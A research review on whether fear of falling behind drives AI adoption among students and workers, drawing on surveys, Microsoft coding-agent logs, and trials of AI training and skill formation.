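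The pressure seems to apply particularly to graded work done at home. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), the paper based on the Dartmouth survey, reports that many students feel they must use AI on such work to keep up. In the national sample, 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair. In a supervised exam without AI, students who use it elsewhere have an advantage only if it helped them prepare.

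This kind of pressure can lead students to use AI against their own preference. In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed eight South Korean students and recent graduates in computer science or electrical engineering for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). One did his assignments alone at first, but then found that everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores. He felt that he no longer had room to make mistakes and learn from them, and said he "had no choice but to use it too".

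His case is much like that of the economics student who would write her own outlines if her seminar gave up AI. He got the same grade in related courses on machine learning and deep learning, but felt he had learned much more in the machine learning course. The deep learning course, he said, "just felt like I got better at using GPT."

Another interviewee said they would fall behind without AI, and a third called not using it "just stupid". Yu and Moon report that all eight felt some version of this pressure, though not equally. One still tried to avoid shortcuts but often gave in because he was short of time. Removing the competition might not be enough for him, since he would still have too much to do.

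The interviews show that the fear can change what a student does, but they don't show how often this happens. Yu and Moon recruited all eight participants through their own contacts, from two closely related fields in a country where AI use is unusually high. AI is also very good at programming assignments, so a student who refuses it may fall further behind in these courses than in a history seminar.

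Students may also use competition to justify something they would do anyway. In *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 US universities who used AI for writing assignments, and identified 23 ways they defended it. The most common defense was that an assignment was "busywork" with little value for learning. Students often added that AI saved time.

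Some students also defended using AI as a way to keep up with others. One said that if everyone else used ChatGPT, "they're ahead of me because they just saved four hours." The advantage here is time rather than a better grade, so fear of falling behind is hard to separate from convenience. The student would presumably like to save four hours even if nobody else did. Another complained that classmates who submitted unchecked AI text got higher grades.

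Fifteen of the 20 students interviewed by Kim and colleagues changed their reasoning during their interviews, sometimes contradicting themselves. This is a problem for any survey about people's reasons, because their answers may depend on which defence comes to mind first. Kim and colleagues interviewed only students who already used AI for writing, and asked them about ethics, so the study shows how these students justify using AI but not why they started.

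### What students believe about their classmates

Pressure from peers depends on what students think their peers are doing. Students at Middlebury guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of the same respondents reported using it at least occasionally. The questions were not identical, but the figures are close, so students there seem to have been right that most of their peers used AI.

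Their beliefs about how others use AI may be less accurate. In *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, Whitford (2026) reported the following figures from the national sample of the Dartmouth survey.

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
| Getting problem-set answers without understanding them | 11% | 49% |
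| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

The gap is largest for the uses that students have most reason to hide. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that some students are hiding their own cheating, but that students may also overestimate how often others cheat.

Students may also have been thinking of the worst behaviour they had seen. If 8% of students copied AI text, someone who knew eight classmates well would have about an even chance of knowing at least one who did, so a figure of 50% could be accurate. But by the same reasoning, almost everyone would know somebody who used AI to explain concepts, and only 58% said that their peers did this. For that question at least, students seem to have had typical classmates in mind.

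The Hechinger Report describes another explanation researchers have offered for such gaps. AI is very visible on campus because students talk about ChatGPT and have it open on their laptops. A student who sees it on many screens in the library cannot tell whether it is explaining a theorem or writing an essay.

If students do overestimate how much others copy, some are responding to competition that does not exist, and by responding they could make the belief true, as in the worked example with c = 15. The survey cannot show whether this is happening, because it compares two sets of answers and does not record what students actually did.

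### The fear of being caught

Fear can also keep students away from AI. In an online survey of 98 undergraduates mentioned by The Hechinger Report, respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. One thought students hid their AI use because they feared being caught and possibly expelled.

Students at Middlebury expected class rules to make a large difference to whether they used AI. When Contractor and Reyes asked how likely they were to use it in a class that allowed it freely, 52.5% said likely or extremely likely, compared with 13.3% for a class that banned it. The students were telling researchers from their own college what they intended to do, so they may have overstated how closely they would follow the rules.

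The students Kim and colleagues interviewed often responded to the risk by hiding their use. Some ran their essays through AI detectors before handing them in. One student, whose instructor allowed AI as long as students disclosed their prompts, submitted only the first few because the full list would have looked bad. Another badly wanted to obey a strict ban but broke it, and said the rule was only "creating moral conflict". The study included only students who used AI, so it missed any whom the same fear had kept from using it.

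Some Middlebury students complained that those who obey a ban on AI are at a disadvantage compared with those who use it secretly. An honest student in such a class risks a lower grade if she obeys the ban and an accusation of cheating if she doesn't. The more classmates she suspects of using AI, the more likely she may be to use it too.

### How much of the demand is fear

The experiment gives a rough upper estimate of how much fear of falling behind adds to what parents would pay for better AI. They would pay $28 when 80% of teenagers use AI, and about $11 less, or two-fifths, when only 20% do. Some of the $11 may come from social learning or from seeing the four scenarios side by side. But the remaining $17 may include some fear, because a child can fall behind even a minority of users. Fear is therefore probably a substantial part of what parents would pay, but not most of it.

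These surveys include no comparable price for students. Around two in five feel they have to use AI because of their peers, but when they explain their use in their own words, they more often mention saving time or getting help. Most students probably use AI mainly for convenience and learning. A clear explanation of a difficult concept can help nearly everyone, whether or not their classmates use AI.

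Fear of falling behind is more likely to matter for uses of AI that students consider harmful. In the national sample, 84% said that using AI for writing can hurt students' writing skills. A student who believes this may still let AI draft an essay for lack of time, or because they believe that half the class is doing the same and that the teacher will grade the essays against each other.

A university could test whether fear of falling behind leads students to use AI. It could grade some randomly chosen sections of a course on a curve and others against a fixed standard, with the same assignments and AI rules. AI would save students as much time in either kind of section, and they could learn as much from its explanations. If students in the curved sections used it more to draft their essays, competition would be the likely cause.

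## Whether workers adopt AI for fear of falling behind

Researchers can use employers' software logs to study when workers start using an AI tool, without asking the workers themselves. These logs suggest that people are much more likely to try a tool once their coworkers use it. It is less clear that they do so for fear of falling behind, and worry about losing out to others can also lead people to use AI less.

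### How a coding tool spread at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company offered two new command-line AI agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. An engineer types an instruction into a text window, and the agent writes and runs code with some independence. Microsoft's staff had already had other versions of Copilot for several years, so the study shows who takes up an additional AI tool, much as the experiment with parents measured demand for better AI.

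The findings on who started using the tools cover only Copilot CLI. The researchers excluded divisions and individuals that also had access to Claude Code, so that everyone in this part of the study faced the same choice. For each week from 5 January to 29 April, they took the engineers who had not yet opened Copilot CLI and checked which of the people around them had used it in the previous 14 days.

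| Coworkers who used the tool | Who they are | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | Engineers who report up to the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The direct manager | The engineer's own boss | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | Engineers who regularly review each other's code | +54% | Similar to trying it |

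Each row compares engineers with others in the same week and broad division who had no such coworkers using the tool. The comparison adjusts for seniority, years at Microsoft, how much code they had been producing and how often they had used the older Copilot. An engineer counted as continuing if they used Copilot CLI on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use.

The percentages refer to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 5% of the engineers whose skip-level peers don't use the tool try it in a given week. If the odds are 216% higher for engineers with many skip-level peers who use it, about 14% of those engineers will try it.

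### Why following coworkers need not mean fear

Suppose six of the twenty engineers under one senior manager start using Copilot CLI in February, and a seventh follows in March. She may have watched a colleague fix a stubborn bug with it, an example of social learning. She may expect the six to overtake her for the next promotion. Or the senior manager may have told everyone to try it. The company's records would look the same in each case. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention the first and third explanations, that engineers see a strategy work for their peers and that a manager's use reflects an open or implied order.

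Engineers may also have adopted the tool without influencing each other. Similar people tend to work together, often on similar tasks. If a team starts a project that suits the tool, its members may all try it within a few weeks without discussing it. Comparing people within a broad division does not remove differences between the teams inside it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate peer influence from this kind of clustering, so the figures in the table probably overstate how much engineers affect each other.

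The increase in odds was four times as large for skip-level peers, some of whom an engineer may hardly know, as for reviewer peers, who read each other's code. This hints that engineers were not mainly learning from seeing what the tool could do, since one might then expect reviewer peers to matter most. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) suggests that engineers treat use among skip-level peers as a sign of what the organisation values, which could make them anxious about their standing. But people under the same senior manager also hear the same announcements and work on related products, which could produce the same pattern without any anxiety.

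Cat Hicks, a psychologist interviewed in the same article, describes two kinds of workplace. In one, people see everyone around them adopting a tool and find it exciting. In the other, they think they will "look like a fool" if they don't use it, and that their boss will punish them. Hicks points out that the adoption figures from the two workplaces look identical in the short term.

### Whether continued use reveals the motive

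Looking at who keeps using a tool may only partly separate the motives for adopting it, because coworkers still seem to matter after the first try. Daniel Russo, a software-engineering researcher, told LeadDev that "trying is social; staying is about fit", but the Microsoft data support this only in part. The link with skip-level peers and managers was much weaker for continued use than for first use, though it did not disappear. Engineers with many skip-level peers on Copilot CLI had 66% higher odds of continuing, while those who had produced at least two code changes per week before the rollout had 31% higher odds than those who had produced none.

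This does not isolate fear either. An engineer who feared being overtaken would have reason to keep using the tool for as long as her rivals did, but so would one whose colleagues kept showing her new uses for it. Engineers in an internal survey said they had used the tools to build things for their whole team, which may give the others a further reason to use them too.

Many engineers also had a reason to keep using the tools, which appear to have helped them. In a separate analysis of Copilot CLI and Claude Code, Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into a program. They estimated that engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January merged 24% more pull requests over the following four months than they otherwise would have, with a 95% probability that the increase was between 14.5% and 33.7%. They based the estimate of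 what these engineers would otherwise have merged on the output of engineers who never used either tool. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but chance could account for the difference.

The early users had chosen to start, so they may have been about to produce more anyway. The researchers checked for this by repeating the calculation with an invented starting date in October 2025, and found no increase. They also compared each engineer's own weeks, and found that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. Some of those busy weeks may have had easier tasks. Engineers who make many small changes also get a higher count of pull requests than those who make a few good ones. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns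 GitHub.

The 24% gain in output can give engineers two reasons to adopt the tool. An engineer may welcome the extra work she gets done, whatever anyone else does. She may also have a realistic fear of being without the tool, because if her manager compares engineers by how many changes they merge, those who don't use it will drop in the ranking even though their work is as good as before. The same thing happens in the worked example with the class average.

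Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, although people in their first year at the company were slightly quicker to try it than long-serving staff. In SHRM's survey, early-career workers reported the most pressure, so if pressure led directly to adoption, junior engineers should have been among the first to try the tool. They may have been content with the older Copilot, or found the new tool harder to use. Some respondents to Microsoft's internal survey thought that it suited senior engineers better, since they know how to divide up a task and can tell when the result is wrong.

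### What workers say they fear

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 65% of people who use AI fear falling behind unless it helps them adapt quickly, according to Tom's Hardware. The poll covered 20,000 workers in 10 countries, but GeekWire reports that it excluded anyone who did not already use AI at work. Without non-users for comparison, it cannot show whether fearful people are more likely to start using AI.

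The wording is also vague. A worker who agrees with the statement may be thinking of faster colleagues, of new technology in general or of a boss who keeps asking about AI. Resume Now's poll asked specifically about coworkers gaining an advantage, and only 39% said they feared this. The two samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Microsoft, like Resume Now, stands to gain from such worries.

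In most of its surveys, Gallup finds that only 3% to 4% of workers think it very likely that new technology, automation or AI will eliminate their job within five years. The share is higher among frequent AI users, and the gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

Even so, this fear can't be the main reason for most of the frequent use of AI. If 4% of all employees had this fear and all of them were among the 32% who use AI at least a few times a week, they would make up only one in eight of those users. Milder worries could affect many more people, and so could the fear of being passed over for a promotion or raise, which the question does not cover.

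### When fear holds people back

According to Fortune (2026), some chief executives link layoffs to AI partly because they expect this to motivate the remaining staff to adopt it. De Witte, a researcher quoted in the article, says there is "massive empirical evidence showing the absolute opposite", because insecurity lowers performance. This is a good reason not to frighten employees, but it doesn't show whether frightened employees use AI, since a worker who fears for her job might do it worse and still use AI every day.

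*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), a survey of 2,257 employees, offers more direct evidence. It distinguishes four things workers may feel AI threatens: the way they work, their control over it, their skills, and their status or position. People who perceived more change in their work used AI more often and for longer. Those who felt AI threatened their status or position tended to use it less, though this link was weak and not consistently statistically significant.

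Fear of falling behind is close to fear of losing status and position. If such fear made people heavy users of AI, the survey should show a positive link between fear and use, but it does not. However, the survey measured both at the same time. Fear may have pushed people to adopt the tools and then faded as they became good with them, which would hide its effect. Fear could also lead some workers to practise and discourage others, leaving little difference on average.

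Fear could discourage people from learning a new tool, because learning involves asking naive questions, trying things that fail and being slow for a while. *Safety First* (2026) argues that people are more likely to explore new tools when they feel safe doing so, which psychologists call psychological safety. The paper suggests that the demands of the job may matter more once a tool is part of someone's routine. *New Future of Work Report 2025*, a Microsoft summary of research (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that employees experiment more with AI, and share more of what they learn, when they feel safe and trust their organisation.

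Workers may also put off learning because their current targets come first. In Microsoft's poll, 45% of AI users said it felt safer to focus on current goals than to redesign their work with AI. Since 65% feared falling behind, at least one in ten must have held both views. Someone can reasonably hold both. An insurance analyst with forty claims to settle by Friday may expect to recoup the time spent automating part of her work within two months, but still put it off because her manager will notice a missed target this week and not a delay in learning.

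For some workers, the competition is a reason to give up. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) describes interviews with people in bridge jobs, which people take between their main career and full retirement. They felt less valued than younger colleagues, who were quicker to build AI into their work. One freelance writer, who used to earn four or five cents a word, wondered whether the job was still worth doing now that younger writers on the same platform offered to work for one cent. Another worker did not know which of her skills would remain useful or how to learn new ones.

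In the worked example, students who start furthest behind have the most to gain from AI, but the cost of using it is the same for every student. The writer has fewer years left in which to use a new skill and may take longer to learn it. The work he would then compete for pays a fifth or a quarter of his old rate. Interviews cannot show how many workers are in this position, and surveys of people who use AI at work will miss those who have left.

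### The cost of being seen to use AI

A worker can also lose standing by using AI, if others think it makes her lazy or less able. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether worrying about this changes behaviour. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US-based freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to do it again at double the rate.

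A human-resources specialist rated the workers to help decide who received the offer. For one randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were correct. For another, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

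Workers whose reliance on AI stayed private switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for workers whose reliance was visible to the specialist. The visible group was less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to follow the AI, so by switching less often they gave up some correct answers.

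Almog also tried to reassure a third group, who learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform. Adopting a few of the AI's recommendations should not have made these workers look incompetent, but they avoided the AI just as much.

To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. For some workers, the feedback would also state whether they had used AI more or less than average. These workers were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence. They seem to have worried more about appearing unable to think for themselves than about appearing lazy.

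Their worry was realistic. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and paid them based on how accurate their eventual partner was, so they had no financial reason to consider anything else. They still gave lower ratings to people who relied on AI. On average, adopting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer.

The freelancers were competing for a limited number of better-paid jobs, much like students competing for top marks on a curve, so they had a reason to use AI less when an evaluator could see it. But Almog changed only what the evaluator saw, not how much competition there was, so the experiment does not show that rivalry caused the whole effect. Some of the freelancers may have used AI less because they were embarrassed, since people in a companion study also used it less when others could see it, even when no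 money depended on the impression they made.

### Punishing people who rely on a model

People can disapprove of others' AI use so strongly that they will pay to express it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), Niszczota and Grützner first had 143 people count emojis in five pictures. Some of them could click a button to see the correct answer from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone who got all five right earned a £1 bonus on top of a fixed fee.

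Another 491 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, then each received 40 pence. They could keep it or spend it, for no gain, on destroying other people's bonuses, with each penny destroying five pence. Each person made this choice for recipients at every level of AI use, all of whom had earned the full bonus, and the researchers carried out one choice at random.

| Tasks done with the model, out of five | Bonus destroyed when the use was on record | Bonus destroyed when the recipient reported it |
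|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to the model, so some would destroy money even when the recipient could not have used it. They destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who relied on the model for every task. Participants also destroyed slightly more when a recipient claimed not to have used the model than when the record proved it. Avoiding AI may therefore not fully protect a worker's reputation if others doubt her word.

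The average of 36% partly reflects a minority who destroyed a large share. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less of the bonus of someone who had relied wholly on the model, at a cost to themselves of at most four pence. The task also made AI use look bad, because counting frogs in a grid of emojis has little purpose except to test effort, and people who used the model avoided that effort. A client who receives a sound report two days early has less reason to object to AI use. Participants also saw every level of use during the experiment, which may have encouraged them to treat heavy users more harshly than light ones.

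Studies of more ordinary work also find a penalty for using AI, though a milder one. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers who believed that AI had helped a software engineer rated the engineer's competence lower for identical code. The rating fell by 6% for men and 13% for women. Another experiment in their summary found no difference between men and women, so it is uncertain whether women generally face a larger penalty.

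The penalty may shrink as AI use spreads. In the emoji experiment, people who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as the recipient's use rose. Butler and colleagues similarly report that managers and other evaluators who have experience with AI and think well of it judge AI users less harshly. But people who dislike AI may also avoid using it, so experience alone may not change their minds.

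### What a manager's example can change

These findings suggest another explanation for what happened at Microsoft. The company encourages its staff to use AI, and an engineer whose manager uses Copilot CLI can be fairly sure that the manager won't think less of her for using it too. Some of the 82% increase in the odds of trying the tool may therefore come from engineers who already wanted to use it and, after seeing others do so, no longer feared being judged, rather than from engineers who began to fear falling behind.

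People who still expect disapproval for using AI have reason to hide it. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Hidden use weakens the pressure on other workers, who can't fear an advantage they don't know about. Students may overestimate how often their classmates copy from AI, but workers in an office where people disapprove of AI could easily underestimate how much their colleagues use it. Where the boss rewards AI use, the same concern for appearances gives workers a reason to exaggerate theirs.

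## What skilled use of AI consists of and how long it stays useful

Trials from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some people use AI much better than others. But a short lesson can teach part of the skill, and newer models make other parts unnecessary, so people who fear falling behind may be wrong to assume that others' lead will last.

### The parts of the skill

Suppose an analyst at an electric cargo bike company has until Friday to write a market report on whether it should start selling in Austria. She has a chatbot and an AI agent, which can browse websites and fill in spreadsheets for hours on its own. To use them well, she needs to do at least five things.

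| Part of the skill | What the analyst does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to hand over | Has AI summarise competitors' websites and German reviews, but telephones three dealers herself | What the tool does well, and which facts nobody has published |
| Stating the task | Explains that the board will decide on a launch, and that only bikes built to carry loads count | What the board will ask, and how the trade defines its products |
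| Judging the result | Notices that a sales figure is too high and finds out why | Roughly how large the market should be |
| Fitting AI into a workflow | Has a colleague check the figures before anyone draws the charts | Who does what in the firm, and which errors would cost most |
| Directing an agent | Asks for prices from forty dealers, checks the first five, and forbids it to contact anyone | How to divide the job, and what an agent might do unsupervised |

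The chatbot might write in its draft that Austrians buy 60,000 cargo bikes a year. The analyst knows that the market leader sold 3,000 and has about a fifth of the market, so the total should be near 15,000. She checks and finds that the chatbot counted every electric bike with a luggage rack. A colleague who knew every feature of the chatbot but nothing about bikes would have had no reason to question the figure.

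Judging an AI tool's answer depends mostly on knowing the subject. Walke and Föller (2025), in *Generative AI Usage of University Students*, interviewed eleven people in Germany who were studying alongside a job. One of them saw little sense in asking ChatGPT about an unfamiliar topic, because "you simply can't judge" the answer. That is a little overstated, since a beginner can still open a cited source or run a program to see whether it works, but beginners often won't know which statements in a long answer to check.

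Stating the task also requires knowledge of the subject, because the analyst can't ask for only load-carrying bikes until she knows that the distinction matters. Knowledge of the tool matters more when she chooses which tasks to give it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI improved consultants' work on tasks within its ability and made it worse on tasks beyond it. Workers find it hard to tell these tasks apart, and the boundary moves with every new model.

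Early mistakes do more harm when an agent does the work. If it records some dealers' prices with sales tax and others without, all forty rows may look plausible, but the average will be wrong. Checking the first five rows takes a few minutes. For similar reasons, some Microsoft engineers thought Copilot CLI suited senior staff better.

### Measuring the skill

Researchers have tried to measure how well people use AI separately from how much they know. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to study for at least three hours a day for three days to teach themselves how large language models work. One randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except large language models.

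The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final exam, but the gains varied widely between students. "AI interaction competence" predicted who would gain most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise requests, filter and verify the answers, and refine them over several rounds. Students with little of it gained little from ChatGPT or even did worse by using it.

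However, the students had rated this competence themselves before the trial, and confident people may also be more motivated. The choice of subject is another problem, because the exam tested how language models work, and somebody who uses them well has probably learned something about that. A trial on medieval history would better separate skill with the tool from knowledge of the subject.

### What training can teach

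Good trials of AI training are scarce. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most informative, held in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in autumn 2025. The researchers taught students to ask a chatbot for help with learning instead of for the solution. They scored each request on whether it covered six things: the role the AI should play, the student's level, the problem, what the student found difficult, what the AI should not give away, and how it should teach.

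The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four lessons. The table covers the 431 students who completed every stage, out of 1,024 in the course.

| Lesson | Typical time | Gain in score right afterwards | Gain six weeks later | Final exam result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67.2% |
| Comic strips with example requests | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 70.8% |
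| Picking each part of a request from three options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69.1% |
| Picking each part, then writing it with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71.0% |

Every group received some instruction, so the small gain after the reminder could also have come from practice with the test or from the rest of the course. Comparing the longer lessons with the reminder is safer. After six weeks, the comic strips had added 9 points more than the reminder, and the 37-minute exercise had added 18 points more.

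By the later test, more than half of the initial gain from each longer lesson had disappeared. Students had mostly stopped telling the AI what role to play, for example, but they still mentioned their own level more often than before the lesson. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, which had a single question, answered on paper, about a topic the course had not covered.

The exam results did not differ significantly between the groups, and the data rule out differences of more than about 8 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues therefore showed that a short lesson changes how students write requests, but not that it helps them learn to program. In the tests, students wrote a request for a fictional classmate, so the results don't show what they typed for their own homework.

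Guidance did improve learning in a smaller trial, in which 95 undergraduates with no background in construction reviewed material on construction engineering. According to *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), students who had only the lecture slides averaged 15.4 on a test afterwards. Those who also had an AI assistant averaged 15.7, and those who had the assistant and a framework for writing requests averaged 18.9. The framework helped with questions that required an explanation but made little difference to factual recall.

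Contractor and Reyes calculate in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) that the guided group outscored the slides-only group by 0.86 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 80% of the slides-only group. The guided students had applied the framework to the same material that was on the test. The Toronto students' results hardly changed, perhaps because their lesson came in week 8 of the course and the exam covered far more than they could have studied with its help.

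Trials with employees are harder to interpret. Farach and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, ran one with 388 staff of the clothing retailer Gap at a one-day training event. Some learned the features of Microsoft's Copilot, while others learned to treat it as a "thought partner" whose answers they should question and refine. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI, and another AI model graded the responses.

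The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 points out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that chance could easily produce. Since 68% of all documents got full marks, there was little room for higher scores. In the "thought partner" group, 77% of the documents were perfect, compared with 62% in the other, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the scores. More than half of the "thought partner" group handed in nothing.

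At the same event, some pairs of employees had to follow a fixed workflow for a joint plan. They discussed the plan by video, then had Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Their plans averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for pairs who worked as they liked. Of the pairs with the fixed workflow, 27% produced no plan, compared with 4% of the others, and many could not get the video meeting to work. They also did the task in the afternoon and the others in the morning, though tiredness is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A workflow that suits one team can evidently slow another down, so an employer can't teach this part of the skill by handing out a procedure.

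None of these trials taught people to direct an agent for several hours. That may take longer to learn than writing a good request, because each attempt takes longer and a mistake may not show until the end.

### How fast the skill ages

Prompt-wording tricks go out of date fastest. Users of earlier chatbots learned to add phrases such as "think step by step", which made the model write out its reasoning before answering. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study from April 2026, a prompt of this kind made the model's diagnoses 5 percentage points more accurate than a plain prompt did. Many current models reason in steps without being asked, so the phrase has less to add.

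Other instructions have become product features. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points to learning modes such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, which aim to build understanding instead of just giving answers. Such a mode can supply three of the six things the Toronto students learned to write: the AI's role, the limits on what it reveals and the teaching method. Students still have to explain what confuses them.

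A part of the skill is therefore likely to last if it depends on information that only the user has. The cargo-bike analyst no longer needs a clever opening phrase, but she must still explain that the board distrusts forecasts after last year's failed launch. One student interviewed by Walke and Föller compared ChatGPT to a newborn that needed everything explained each time. An assistant with access to the firm's files and past conversations needs less explanation, so even some of this work may become unnecessary.

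Knowledge of the subject stays useful longer, but users have to apply it differently once a model's knowledge exceeds theirs. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and newer models are far more capable.

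The physicians with GPT-4 thus had a tool that diagnosed better than they did, yet they hardly benefited. They may have written poor prompts, clung to their first idea or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. If the last one is right, good judgement includes recognising when the tool is right and the user is wrong. The analyst could likewise reject a correct figure because it contradicted her estimate of 15,000 bikes, if she had based that estimate on sales from three years ago and the market had quadrupled since.

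Skill with AI could also matter less as models improve, because everyone would get good results. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used an AI assistant intensively did well on a task regardless of how much time and effort they put in. But education still affected how well they used the assistant and how well they worked without it.

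These experiments can't show a trend, because each took place at one stage of the technology. A better test would be to give skilled and unskilled users the same tasks, with an old model and a new one, and see whether the gap in their performance is smaller with the new model. Counting job advertisements for "prompt engineers" couldn't replace this test, since the title could disappear either because the skill has become worthless or because employers now expect it in every job.

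Better models also don't seem to make people learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. The tasks may have been easy enough for either model.

### What happens to the skill underneath

The analyst can catch the tool's mistake because she learned her trade before she used AI for it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using an ability a person already has from forming a new one. AI can help with the first while hindering the second. Three randomised trials found widely different results when people had to work without AI after learning with it.

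*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the Turkish school trial mentioned in the warning to parents. During practice, students using an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better than those using only their textbook and notes, and students using a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse than the textbook group, while the tutoring group did about the same as the textbook group.

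Practice results were therefore almost no guide to what the students had learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes the same pattern in a trial with 69 young beginners in programming. Those with an AI code generator did 1.67 standard deviations better during training but no better in the test that followed. The students in Turkey who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

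According to The Hechinger Report, the Turkish students often just asked the chatbot for the answer, and it solved only about half the problems correctly. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would help students who picked up wrong methods from the chatbot but also make copying more tempting.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students from those labs scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 61% of those without AI.

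A week later the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. The first test had only five questions, so the group's advantage on it amounted to a third of a question. Some students broke the rules during that test, more of them in the AI group, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains only a modest part of the gain.

In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior programmers worked with a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower, so it is not the same measure as the 17% in the study from Turkey.

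According to Anthropic's account of the trial, results within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI, and took only about two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The groups were tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway.

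### Why the trials disagree

The results make more sense when one asks whether AI did the part of the work that taught people what the test measured.

| Trial | What AI could do for the learner | What the later test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Solve the practice problems | Solving similar problems |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explain the topic or draft the essay | Knowledge of the topic |
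| Shen and Tamkin | Write and repair the code | Reading and repairing code, and the concepts behind it |

Turkish students who copied solutions missed the practice they needed for the exam. At Middlebury, by contrast, AI could do some of the writing while students still did the reading. Students with access to AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information. More of them asked for explanations than for drafts, which suits a test of knowledge.

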